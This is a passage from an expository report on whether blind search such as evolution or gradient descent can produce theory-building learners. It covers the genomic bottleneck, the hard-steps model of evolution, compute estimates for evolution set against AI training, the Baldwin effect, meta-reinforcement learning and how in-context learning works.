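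10¹¹ × 1,000 × 37 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each letter is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits, which makes 6 × 10⁹ bits in total. A list of the human brain's connections would be some 600,000 times too long to fit. The genome of a small worm, *C. elegans*, could hold such a list for the worm. Its 302 neurons have about 7,000 connections, which take some 63,000 bits to list, and its genome holds about 200 million bits.

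Human genes therefore have to encode general rules for growing a brain, and experience has to settle many of the details. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. He thinks it may even help, because compressing the instructions favours rules that work in many situations. He also stresses how much still gets through, since spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch. But the limit constrains nativists too. Whatever people know innately about objects, numbers and other minds has to fit into 750 megabytes, together with the instructions for the liver and the immune system. (The genome is also short in the way that "Text of *Hamlet*" is short. It does its work only inside a living cell, which supplies the machinery for reading it.)

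Nativism describes the inner learner, so none of this shows that the outer search had a theory. If infants are born expecting objects to be solid, that is because natural selection favoured ancestors whose brains developed in this way, and selection had no theory of objects. If nativism is correct, engineers may have to give a machine some knowledge of objects, or run a search long enough to find it, as evolution did.

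### Do language models inherit their theories?

Language models are the hardest case to classify. Nobody writes Newton's laws into the program, but the training text includes physics textbooks and the papers in which scientists proposed and attacked theories. One can count this text as inherited theory or as data.

If a search that draws on inherited theory is not theory-free, a language model that explains Mercury's orbit is no evidence that theory-free search can produce a theorist, because people had already done the hard part. Even a new theory from such a model would be partly theirs. But the same standard would disqualify every modern scientist. Einstein, for example, had studied Newton and Maxwell and needed Grossmann's help with the geometry. The argument from evolution would still hold, since somebody must have formed the first theories with nothing to read, but it would have to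 rely on people about whom we know almost nothing.

If the text is only data, training a language model can still be a theory-free search. Gradient descent reduces the error on a page of Newton in the same way as on a page of astrology, and marks neither as true. A language model that built a new theory would then be a second success for theory-free search, after evolution. However, that success would depend on text people had already written, and would be little evidence of what the same search could do without it.

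The two descriptions agree on the facts and differ over who gets the credit. A more useful question is how much of a particular answer the text already contained. Ebtekar and colleagues define a quantity that suits this, which in simplified form is

information in the text about the answer = K(answer) − K(answer, given the text)

where K is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the answer. If the text includes a course on general relativity, the second term is tiny, because the program only has to say where to look. If the text stops in 1900, it is larger, although the text would still supply Maxwell's equations and the mathematics of curved space. Nobody can compute K exactly, and the formula ignores time. A library contains observations that no amount of thinking could replace, such as Mercury's positions, but also conclusions that somebody with only the observations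 could have reached after centuries of work. The formula gives no credit for those centuries.

Researchers can also train networks without human text. Ebtekar and colleagues describe work by Jordi Grau-Moya and others (2024), who trained a network on the output of randomly generated programs instead of real data, so that it learned to approximate Solomonoff's method. The network predicts sequences and doesn't build theories. Its designers still had to choose a language for the random programs, and by the no-free-lunch theorem its success on new sequences must depend partly on the network's design as well as on the training data.

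### How much must be built in

A search can start from very little, though the people who reject the question are right that none starts from nothing. Goldblum and colleagues mention that a vision model close to the best of its time fits into 280 characters of code, although the code relies on a large software library. In one study of planetary motion, a network had learned only to extend the curves, but adding three biases was enough to get Newtonian forces from it.

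The dispute is therefore about how much bias a search needs at the start, and what kind. Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" in effect predicts that a few general biases will do, given enough computing power. Lake and his colleagues expected machines to need an intuitive physics and psychology, whether built in or learned. Both could be right, because a search that starts with less can find the rest if it runs for longer. Evolution, the only search known to have produced theorists from chemistry, took about four billion years.

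## What evolution's success cost, and how far luck explains it

The figure of four billion years comes from Earth, the only planet whose history we know. If life on most planets never leads to anyone who builds theories, Earth's search was unusually short, and an engineer who wanted to repeat it would have to plan for many failed searches too. Even if Earth was lucky, its history still shows that a theory-free search can produce theorists.

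### What our own existence tells us

Shulman and Bostrom compare two possible universes. In one, nervous systems improve smoothly, and most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. In the other, only one planet with life in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. The inhabitants of either universe would find that evolution had produced them, because only planets where observers evolved have anyone to look at the evidence. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

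Whether our existence is still evidence depends on an unsettled question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

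Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, here everyone God created. Heads and tails are equally probable before you see your room number. You were certain to get one of the first ten rooms under heads but had only a 1% chance under tails, so seeing the number makes heads 100 times as probable as tails, which gives heads a probability of 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with many observers. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so it is 100 times as probable as heads before you see your room number. Seeing the number then brings the probability of heads to 50%.

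The two assumptions lead to very different conclusions about evolution. If you reason as a random member of all evolved intelligent beings, your existence favours neither universe, because every such being in both universes finds that evolution succeeded. If you add the self-indication assumption, the odds of the first universe over the second rise by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because the first contains that many times more people in your position. Shulman and Bostrom point out that biological evidence favouring the second universe by a factor of a trillion trillion would hardly reduce those odds.

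That seems too easy a way to learn about biology. By the same reasoning, anyone who gives the slightest probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Some philosophers accept this, but those who reject it must look for evidence in Earth's history that the selection effect hasn't distorted.

### Carter's hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the date of our arrival is such evidence, and that it suggests we were lucky. Evolution took about 4.5 billion years to produce us, and he assumed that the Sun would keep the Earth habitable for about 10 billion. He saw no connection between the speed of evolution and the lifetime of a star, so he expected the average time intelligence takes to evolve to be either far shorter than the Sun's life or far longer. If it were far shorter, we should have appeared much earlier in the Earth's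 history. He therefore concluded that it is probably far longer, and that we live on one of the rare planets where intelligence evolved in time.

Carter supposed that evolution had to pass through a few "hard steps", each of which takes longer on average than the whole habitable period T. Suppose there are n of them, they happen in a fixed order, and step i takes τᵢ years on average. The chance that a step happens in any particular year is then tiny and always the same, so every timetable that fits into the window is about equally probable. On the planets that succeed, the dates of the steps behave like n points thrown at random onto a line of length T. These points cut the line into n + 1 gaps, whose average length is

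T / (n + 1)

The last gap is the time left over after the final step. The chance that a planet completes all the steps is about

Tⁿ / (n! × τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₙ)

If we see only the successes, the hard steps all seem to have taken about equally long, even if some were much harder than others. Hanson (1998) drew attention to this result in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* For example, if planets have 5.6 billion years to complete two successive steps that would take 100 billion and 1,000 billion years on average, about one planet in 6,400 completes both. On those planets, each step takes 1.9 billion years on average, although one is ten times as hard as the other.

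The habitable period now looks shorter than Carter thought, about 5.6 billion years in total, because the brightening Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about 1.1 billion years. Setting the expected time left after n steps, 5.6 / (n + 1), equal to 1.1 gives n ≈ 4. Carter moved from one or two steps to five or six in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Much larger numbers don't fit, because the chance that a successful planet finishes as early as the Earth did is (4.5/5.6)ⁿ, which is 22% for seven steps but about three in ten billion for a hundred.

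This limits how many times we were lucky, but not how lucky we were each time. If both happened on a planet, a step that takes 20 billion years on average would leave the same record as one that takes 10¹⁰⁰ years. The model is therefore compatible with anything from mild luck to a success that nobody could hope to repeat. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) argues that some of the transitions could have been extremely unlikely even on a suitable planet.

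### Perhaps the Earth was simply not ready

Carter rejected the idea that intelligent life evolves quickly on average, partly because he could think of no reason why our arrival should have been delayed. Mills, Macalady and colleagues offer several reasons in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; journal version 2025), mainly a lack of oxygen. People need at least 53–59% of today's atmospheric oxygen, and the Earth has reliably had that much only for about the last 400 million years, or 9% of its history. An open fire needs about 88% of today's level to keep burning. If the Earth was unfit for us for most of its history, we could have arrived late without being improbable.

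Mills and colleagues also question the evidence that the steps were hard. The five most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with nuclei, animals with many cells, and our species. Their dates fit Carter's model rather well. With five steps, it predicts average gaps of 5.6/6 ≈ 0.93 billion years, and the actual gaps average 0.84 billion, though people may have favoured candidates that were evenly spaced. Each step also seems to have happened only once, as one would expect of a very unlikely event.

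But things can look unique for other reasons. The first success may occupy all the available space and leave no room for a second, or earlier successes may have died out without a trace. Mills and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with *Paulinella*, an amoeba that captured photosynthetic bacteria and turned them into permanent parts of its cell about 100 million years ago. Biologists had long believed that complex cells had done anything like this only once, more than a billion years ago, in the ancestors of plants. *Paulinella* has only three known photosynthetic species, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have found out about them.

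This removes Carter's reason for thinking that we must have been lucky, but it doesn't show that we weren't. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) combines the two ideas. Watson thinks photosynthesis and cells with nuclei may have been hard steps, each followed by a long wait while the planet changed. Oxygen built up about half a billion years after photosynthesis began, and complex animals appeared more than a billion years after cells with nuclei. Subtracting 1.5 billion years of waiting from the window leaves 4.1 billion, and 4.1/1.1 − 1 ≈ 2.7, which agrees with Watson's own conclusion that there were two or three hard steps.

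If Watson has correctly identified the evolutionary steps that depended on luck, engineers can largely ignore them, because a computer runs on electricity and doesn't need oxygen or a cell nucleus. Luck would matter to engineers only if the brain's evolution depended on it, either for the first neurons or for the later changes that led to people.

### Crows, octopuses and the last step

The evidence is better for nervous systems. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories and tool use. A crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants may be about as clever as chimpanzees. The selection effect guarantees that we find intelligence among our own ancestors but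 not in molluscs, so these cases are evidence that evolution gets from simple brains to clever ones fairly easily. Apes add less, because they share most of their evolutionary history with us.

Shulman and Bostrom mention two ways in which evolution's success could still have depended on luck. The wormlike common ancestor of humans and octopuses already had neurons, and something about them may have been both very improbable and essential to every intelligent animal since. Also, an octopus's intelligence may be a kind that can't develop much further, just as a chess program can't grow into a general reasoner.

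The bigger problem for this report's question is that none of these animals builds theories as people do. Convergent evolution doesn't cover the distance from Betty's hook to Newton's law, and Carter's model allows one hard step there. It makes two unlikely. Suppose there were four hard steps and the last one produced people. The other three could then have happened at any time in 4.5 billion years, and the chance that one of them fell within the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about

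3 × 6/4,500 = 0.4%

One step is enough to cause trouble, however, if it was the step to theory-building and it was improbable enough.

Mills and colleagues doubt that there was any such step. They cite a comparative study that found some precursor in other animals for every higher mental ability in people, and they suggest that other human relatives, such as the Neanderthals, might have developed a similar intelligence if we hadn't displaced them. That's plausible, but Neanderthals were close relatives of ours and may have inherited the same lucky change. The evolutionary record suggests that clever animals evolve easily, but it provides little evidence about what it takes for one to become able to build theories.

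### Counting evolution's operations

If evolution wasn't especially lucky, we can estimate how much computing it would take to repeat by multiplying the number of neurons alive at a time by the operations needed to simulate a neuron for one second, and then by the number of seconds to be simulated. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is a single addition or multiplication.

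Shulman and Bostrom start with 10¹⁹ insects and give each the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, which makes 10²⁴ neurons. They multiply by ten to include all other animals. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, which is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. The largest uncertainty is the neuron itself. The most abstract models need about one operation per second for each neuron, and the most detailed about 10¹⁰. The total is therefore between

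10²⁵ × 1 × 3 × 10¹⁶ = 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP

and

10²⁵ × 10¹⁰ × 3 × 10¹⁶ = 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a computer would need to perform 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second to finish in one year. The upper figure matches the calculation above, but the lower one is a thousand times smaller than their inputs imply.

The best-known later estimate is in Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which uses several biological comparisons to guess how much computing a transformative AI system would need. For the evolution anchor, Cotra counts nematodes, tiny worms that are among the most numerous animals. Multiplying 10²¹ worms by 10⁴ operations per second per worm and by 10¹⁶ seconds gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. For a worm like *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, this allows about 30 operations per second per neuron, which is why the result lies near the bottom of the other range.

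AI companies rarely publish how much computing they use for training, so Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates it from outside. It estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest estimate it had published at the time. Cotra's figure is 2 × 10¹⁴ times larger, a gap of about 14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). With the recalculated range from Shulman and Bostrom, the gap is 15 to 25 orders of magnitude. Newer models may well have used more than Grok 4, but a training run ten times as large would narrow the gap by only one order of magnitude.

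Rerunning evolution neuron by neuron would take too much energy to be practical. Current AI chips perform roughly 10¹² operations per joule. At that rate, 10⁴¹ operations would consume as much energy as humanity now uses in 170 million years.

### Why the figure may be too high or too low

Most of these operations took place in worms and insects that were not our ancestors and so contributed nothing to human intelligence. Natural selection also often worked against intelligence. A larger brain needs more food and takes longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. An engineer could reward intelligence directly, with gradually harder tests. Shulman and Bostrom think such improvements could reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but they can't say whether by 5, 10 or 25. A reduction of 5 would hardly help,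 while 25 would mean that repeating evolution took less computation than training Grok 4, at least on Cotra's figure.

One can get some idea of the waste by counting only our own line. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10⁷ people at a time. If each brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees took at most

10⁷ × 10¹⁵ × 2 × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP

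This is 50,000 times less than Cotra's total, though a search this short would have to begin with something as capable as an ape.

A single human lifetime takes far less computation than evolution did. Thirty years are about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain performs some 10²⁴ operations by the age of thirty, about 500 times fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Comparing AI with a lifetime assumes that intelligence comes mostly from learning, while comparing it with evolution assumes that the hard part is finding a brain that can learn so well. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* describes the choice in roughly these terms. The lifetime and evolution estimates differ by 17 orders of magnitude, so the computation needed depends heavily on how much of evolution's search an engineer can skip.

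| What is counted | Operations (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain to age 30 | 10²⁴ | 1/500 |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Our line since chimpanzees | up to 2 × 10³⁶ | 4 × 10⁹ |
| All nervous systems (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| All nervous systems (Shulman and Bostrom, recalculated) | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ | 6 × 10¹⁴ to 6 × 10²⁴ |

The figures may also be too low because they include only the animals' brains. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that a simulated evolution would have to compute the environment as well. In the forum discussion of his post, one participant estimated how much this would add. The brains use 10²⁵ operations per second, so using another 4 × 10²⁴ for the environment would hardly change the total. That would provide about 10¹² operations per second for every 10-by-10-metre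 square of the Earth's surface, roughly what a good graphics card can do, which may be enough for a detailed landscape. But if each worm needs its own detailed surroundings, at 10¹¹ operations per second per worm, the total rises by seven orders of magnitude.

Others in the discussion thought that a much simpler world might be enough, with agents playing simple games for an enormously long time. Nobody knows how simple a world can be and still reward developing theories. Training on text avoids the need to simulate a world, because people have already lived in the real one and written about it, but the learner can't act in the world the text describes.

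Repeating evolution would take even more computation if its success depended on luck. If only one planet in a million gets as far as the Earth did, a search that repeats evolution faithfully has to run about a million times, which adds six orders of magnitude. At one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, no gain in efficiency would make the search feasible. So the estimate supports only the fairly weak conclusion that copying evolution's whole search is hopeless. The least demanding theory-free search that works could need almost any smaller amount of computation, perhaps no more than people already use.

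### What selection can learn in a reasonable time

The totals measure how long evolution ran, but selection may be unable to produce some things however long it runs. In "Evolvability" (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which patterns of behaviour evolution can find in a feasible number of generations.

In his model, an organism meets conditions described by n yes-or-no features, such as whether it is dark or whether food is near. It gives a response r(x), either +1 or −1, to each condition x, and the best response is f(x). If D(x) is the fraction of the time that condition x occurs, the organism's performance is

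Perf(r) = Σ D(x) f(x) r(x)

where the sum runs over all conditions. A perfect organism scores 1 and one that responds at random scores 0 on average. In each generation a limited number of mutants meet a limited number of conditions, and selection sees only how well each mutant performed overall. Valiant calls a class of best responses evolvable if selection can get as close to perfect performance as one likes with resources that grow like some fixed power of n, such as n³. Resources that double with every added feature would soon be impossible to supply.

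Some useful rules are evolvable. One example is "respond when it is dark and food is near and no rival is present", at least when all combinations of features are equally common. An organism that checks two of these three features does better than one that checks none, so selection can preserve partial versions of the rule.

Parity rules are not evolvable. A parity rule picks out some of the features and gives +1 if an even number of them are present and −1 otherwise. With 100 features there are 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ such rules. When all combinations of features are equally common, any two different parity rules agree exactly half the time. An organism that has 49 of the 50 relevant features right therefore scores 0, the same as one that has none right, so selection doesn't favor it. A similar problem affects gradient descent, because the average slope contains almost no information about which features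 matter.

Yet the problem is easy to solve with algebra. Each recorded example gives an equation, and a computer can usually identify the rule by solving a little over a hundred of these equations together. Valiant's result therefore limits which responses selection can build directly, but it doesn't prevent selection from producing an animal that learns those responses another way.

Selection could also find the full rule if the environment rewarded simpler rules first. Suppose it rewards the correct rule for one feature, then for two, and so on up to 50. At each stage the search has at most 100 features to try adding, so it needs at most 5,000 trials instead of some 10³⁰. The graded rewards in Avida worked this way. Selection can't introduce a variant that no individual carries, but once a better variant exists, selection can spread it comparatively quickly. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*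 (2026) proves for one model that when a better behaviour is very rare at first, the time selection needs to spread it grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. A variant carried by one individual in a million takes about twice as long to spread as one carried by one in a thousand.

No theorem puts theory-building on either side of Valiant's line. Finding out which stages led to it means asking what evolution actually produced.

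### Brains first, science much later

People with bodies like ours lived in Africa at least 200,000 years ago. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and people have known Newton's law of gravitation for less than 0.2% of our species' history. Judging by some skulls, the shape of the brain may have kept changing until perhaps 35,000 years ago, but that was still long before writing or Newton's law. The ability to learn science must be old, since people whose ancestors separated about 50,000 years ago learn physics equally well.

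One explanation for the delay is that theory-building is largely a product of culture. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their achievements less to individual intelligence than to copying what earlier generations worked out. His best example is bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide. Indigenous people in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, then leave the pulp for two days before baking it. Boiling alone removes most of the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so someone experimenting might well skip the other steps, and the slow poisoning could take years to appear. People who follow the whole procedure are safe even if they don't know why it works.

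This is a problem for Deutsch's claim that a child has to work out the purpose of what she copies. It also suggests that culture is a second theory-free search, in which people vary their practices, keep those that work, and pass them on without an explanation. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in 2019 with chains of five people. Each person adjusted the weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a track, then passed the results to the next person. The wheels became faster, but the last people in the chains understood the physics no better than the first.

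Practices that work without an explanation are not theories. But in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people acquire some of their ways of thinking from culture too. The clearest case is reading, which is too recent for genes to have evolved for it, yet everyone who learns to read develops a specialised area in the brain. Heyes thinks that imitation, language and the ability to understand other minds develop in the same way. In her view, genes supply only a friendlier temperament than a chimpanzee's, more attention to other people, and more powerful general learning. If she is right, theory-building could also be a cultural skill, which some societies put together from writing, mathematics and the habit of public argument.

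The psychologist Alison Gopnik takes nearly the opposite view. She holds that small children form and revise theories, and that scientists continue to use an ability that evolved for childhood. In her experiments, a box lights up when certain blocks, called "blickets", are placed on it. Block A lights the box by itself, and so do A and B together, but B alone doesn't. Children of three and four say that A is a blicket and B isn't, even though the box lit up most of the times that B was on it. When asked to make the box stop, they usually remove A. In a related study from 2007, Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz gave preschoolers a toy with two levers. Children who had only seen both levers pressed together, and so couldn't tell what each one did, kept exploring that toy instead of turning to a new one.

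Culture may have helped these children, who had already had several years of conversation and toys, but it doesn't easily explain why children sometimes outdo adults. In 2014 Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and two colleagues used a box that needed two blocks at once, and found that four- and five-year-olds were quicker than adults to accept this unusual rule.

The experiments don't show a child inventing a new kind of quantity, as Newton did with mass. A child with three blocks, each of which may or may not be a blicket, has only 2³ = 8 possibilities to consider, and the experimenter has supplied the concept. The ability to find causes among familiar things seems at least partly inborn. Proposing unfamiliar causes, writing them down exactly and letting strangers criticize them seems to depend much more on culture, because otherwise people would probably have done it sooner.

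### What each view implies for a search

If Gopnik is right, a search has to find the theory-building mechanism itself. Evolution found it somewhere in the lineage that led to humans, so an engineer may have to repeat much of evolution's work, which may have included Carter's one hard step. But a machine with the mechanism could start building simple theories as soon as it could act on its surroundings.

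If Henrich and Heyes are right, the search needs to find only a very good learner that copies others, but this learner then needs a society. The second search also took computation. About 10¹¹ people have ever lived, and at 10²⁴ operations each, their brains performed at most about 10³⁵ operations. That is a million times less than Cotra's figure for evolution but 200 million times more than the training of Grok 4. A language model gets much of the result without repeating the computation, because people wrote the result down. A machine that started without human text would need other learners to copy and many generations to improve what they pass on.

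Astronomers may be able to test the early part of the luck argument. If Mills and colleagues are right, old Earth-like planets should commonly have oxygen-rich atmospheres. Watson expects telescopes to find planets with atmospheres like the early Earth's, before oxygen built up, but probably none like today's. Neither result would show whether brains evolved through luck. Testing that would require signs of technology elsewhere.

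Experiments with simulated evolution give more direct evidence of what evolution's success required. If simple networks evolved to test causes as children do, in a simulated world that took little computing to run, the worry about the environment would be much weaker. If they repeatedly reached a crow's abilities and then stopped improving, even with far more computing and a richer world, a hard step just before people would look more likely.

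If children who had never been to school and had heard little talk about causes did as well with the blickets as other children, Gopnik's opponents on the role of culture would have to explain that result. Heyes's view would gain support if groups of artificial learners that could copy one another, but started with no method for finding causes, developed one over many generations and taught it to newcomers.

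## Whether search can produce a learner that outdoes the search

Natural selection takes many generations to adapt a species, but it produced humans, who can learn far faster. A preschooler, for example, can find out in a few minutes which block lights up a box. Researchers can study this on a small scale by running a slow search on a computer and testing the learner it produces.

### How learning can help selection

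In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated organisms with 20 possible connections in their brains. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about 1,050,000) ways to set the connections was useful, and getting 19 of them right was worth no more than getting none right. Selection alone therefore has no partial successes to keep, as in the *Hamlet* program when only the whole sentence scores.

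Each connection had its own gene, which either fixed the connection as present, fixed it as absent, or left it open. Each organism tried random settings for its open connections, up to 1,000 times, and stopped if it found the right combination. An organism that succeeded on guess number g had a fitness of

1 + 19 × (1 − g/1,000)

and one that never succeeded had a fitness of 1. With ten correct genes and ten open connections, each guess has one chance in 1,024, so the organism has a 62% chance of succeeding in its lifetime. With only five open connections it needs about 32 guesses, and its fitness is about 19. An organism therefore does better with each additional gene that is right, and selection has a slope to climb. Children inherit their parents' genes but nothing their parents learned. This is the Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in 1896 that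 learning could guide evolution in this way.

In the original run, selection removed most of the wrong genes well before the 50th generation. That took at most 50,000 organisms, far fewer than the million possible settings. But 1,000 organisms with up to 1,000 guesses each can make a million guesses in one generation, so learning reduced the number of organisms needed rather than the number of guesses. This is still an advantage, because making a guess takes an animal much less effort than producing another animal.

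Hinton and Nowlan reported that selection without learning never solved the problem. They thought that even if a perfect organism appeared, mating would break up its combination of genes. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014) showed in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* that this was a mistake. A perfect organism mates about 20 times as often as an ordinary one, and each child has about a 1/19 chance of keeping the whole combination. It therefore leaves about 20/19 ≈ 1.05 perfect children, and the combination spreads. In 14 of their 100 runs without learning, every organism ended up with all 20 correct genes.

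Those runs started with half the genes correct, whereas Hinton and Nowlan had started with a quarter. Starting with a quarter lowers the chance that a random organism is perfect from 1/2²⁰ to 1/4²⁰, or about one in a trillion. In *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, Fontanari and Santos (2017) returned to the original proportions and estimated that the population ends up with all 20 correct genes about once in ten million runs without learning, and once in six with it. So learning can help enormously, but only if selection alone would almost never succeed. When open connections were rare at the start, learning made success less likely.

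Fontanari and Santos also point out that Hinton and Nowlan's 1987 simulation showed only that selection favours the ability to learn, not that learned behaviour becomes innate. The ability to learn is more relevant to theory-building, since people have to learn theories such as Newton's laws. But Hinton and Nowlan wrote the learning method themselves and let each organism recognise the right setting when it found it, so selection determined only how much was left to learning.

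### Training a network to learn

In 2016 two groups let the search find the learning method as well. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained recurrent networks, which carry a set of numbers from one step to the next as a memory. The method, meta-reinforcement learning, works like this:

1. Draw a task at random from a large family of tasks, and clear the network's memory.
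2. Let the network act. At each step it receives its last action and the reward that followed, and updates its memory. Its parameters stay fixed.
3. When the time for this task is up, use ordinary reinforcement learning to adjust the parameters so that the total reward tends to rise.
4. Repeat with a new task.

If W stands for the parameters, p for the distribution of tasks, and r₁ to r_T for the rewards during one task M, the outer search tries to maximise

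J(W) = E_{M∼p}[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

which is the expected total reward on a task drawn at random. (Duan and colleagues also count later rewards slightly less.) Nothing in the formula mentions learning, but a network that doesn't learn will do badly. Suppose that each task is a pair of slot machines, one of which pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and that a coin toss decides which is which. A network that always plays the left machine wins 50 times in 100 plays on average. A network that stays with a machine after a win and switches after a loss wins about 82 times. It can do this only if its memory carries some record of what just happened, so training pushes the parameters towards keeping and using such a record.

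After training, the researchers froze the networks' parameters and tested the networks on new tasks, so anything a network learned from then on had to be in its memory. With ten slot machines and 100 plays, the network of Duan and colleagues won 83.5 times on average, against 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method mathematicians designed for this problem, and 49.9 for random play. With 50 machines and 500 plays, the network won about 439 times and the Gittins index 464. A network of the same design matched the Gittins index when the researchers trained it to copy that method's choices, so the design could represent a better learner than the search had found.

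Wang and colleagues included a task in which getting information meant giving up some immediate reward. The network had five plays on eleven machines. One of the first ten paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount showed which machine paid 5. Trying the first ten in turn until one pays 5 earns 11 on average. Playing the eleventh first earns about 0.55 on that play but 5 on each of the other four, or 20.55 in total. The trained network played the eleventh first, although nobody had told it that this machine was informative.

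This can fairly be called a very small experiment, since the network gives up reward for information and then uses it. But the eleventh machine was informative in every training task, so the network had to learn this only once, over many thousands of tasks, and afterwards only had to read the answer.

The brain may contain a similar pair of learners. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), Wang and others proposed in 2018 that slow learning from rewards shapes the prefrontal cortex, whose changing activity then does the fast learning. They used this to explain, for example, why animals get quicker at learning when successive tasks share a structure. On this account, people have two outer searches, evolution over millions of years and reward learning over a lifetime.

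### Agents that run experiments

In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried the same method on problems of cause and effect. Each problem had five variables, one of them hidden, and each variable could raise, lower or leave unchanged each variable after it. With ten pairs of variables, this gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible causal networks. They kept 408 of these out of training, choosing them so that no training network was the same as a held-out one with its variables relabelled.

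In the main version, the agent first had four steps to experiment. On each step, it set one visible variable to 5 and saw the values of the others. In the quiz that followed, the environment set one variable to −5, and the agent chose a variable and received that variable's value as a reward. Suppose that when the agent set A to 5, B rose to about 5 and C fell to about −5. If the quiz then sets A to −5, the agent should choose C, which will be about 5. On average, choosing at random earns −1.25, and choosing at random among the variables that the environment has not set earns 0.

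Dasgupta and colleagues report that their agents learned to choose informative interventions and, in other versions of the experiment, to draw causal conclusions from observations and answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. Together these abilities cover all three of Pearl's levels. The researchers built no concept of cause into either the agents or the training algorithm. Training took at least ten million steps, but a trained agent needed only four steps to work out a new problem.

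However, the experiments were easy to choose. With four visible variables and four steps, setting each variable once is usually the best plan, and an agent can follow that plan on every problem. The conclusions from observations don't contradict Pearl, because the training problems supplied the causal assumptions that he says observations need. The paper describes problems in which causes always came before their effects in a fixed order, so an agent could learn which way the influence ran.

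Lansdell (2020), in *Towards intervention-centric causal reasoning in learning agents*, points out another simplification, which is that these agents could set a variable directly. An animal or a robot can act only by moving, so it must learn which movements change one thing without changing the rest. Lansdell also used meta-reinforcement learning to teach agents this, and found that the resulting knowledge helped with causal problems in which the agent could only observe.

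### Learning inside a language model's context

Language models have become learners of this kind to some extent, though nobody set out to make them so. Given "1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 →", a good model continues with 12 through in-context learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the examples in the prompt as temporary training data that change the network's internal activity but not its parameters.

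Researchers have two main accounts of how this works, which *Context Collapse* (2026) sets side by side. One is that the network carries out something like gradient descent within its own activity. A small calculation shows how this is possible. To fit y = wx to some examples, start at w = 0 and take one gradient step on half the sum of the squared errors. The result is w = η × Σ xᵢyᵢ, where η is the step size, so the prediction for a new input x is

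η × Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

This is a sum of the example answers yᵢ, each weighted by how well its input xᵢ matches the new one. For the examples above, η = 0.2 gives 0.2 × (3 × 4 + 6 × 8) = 12. Attention, the main operation in a transformer, also computes sums weighted by how well items match. In small transformers trained on such problems, one layer of a simplified form of attention learned to perform a step of this kind, with a step size adapted to the training tasks, and further layers could perform further steps. Gradient descent had thus produced networks that carry out gradient descent themselves while reading a prompt.

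In the other account, which is Bayesian, a network trained on many kinds of task uses the examples to infer which kind it has been given. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) tries to combine the two accounts. In its theory, each layer summarises what the examples have shown so far and determines what to measure next, which allows many more learning methods than gradient descent alone.

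Transformers may learn from context by more than one mechanism. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Some networks memorised the processes and used the context to recognise which one they were seeing. Others estimated the process by counting how often one symbol followed another in the context, so they could also predict new processes. Which method a network used depended on how many processes the training set contained. Both kinds of network can predict familiar processes equally well, so good performance on the training tasks doesn't show that a network has learned how to learn.

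Most of these studies use small networks and artificial data, and what happens inside a large language model is probably messier. But they establish that gradient descent can produce a network that learns by a procedure nobody wrote into it.

### Searching for learning rules and for better agents

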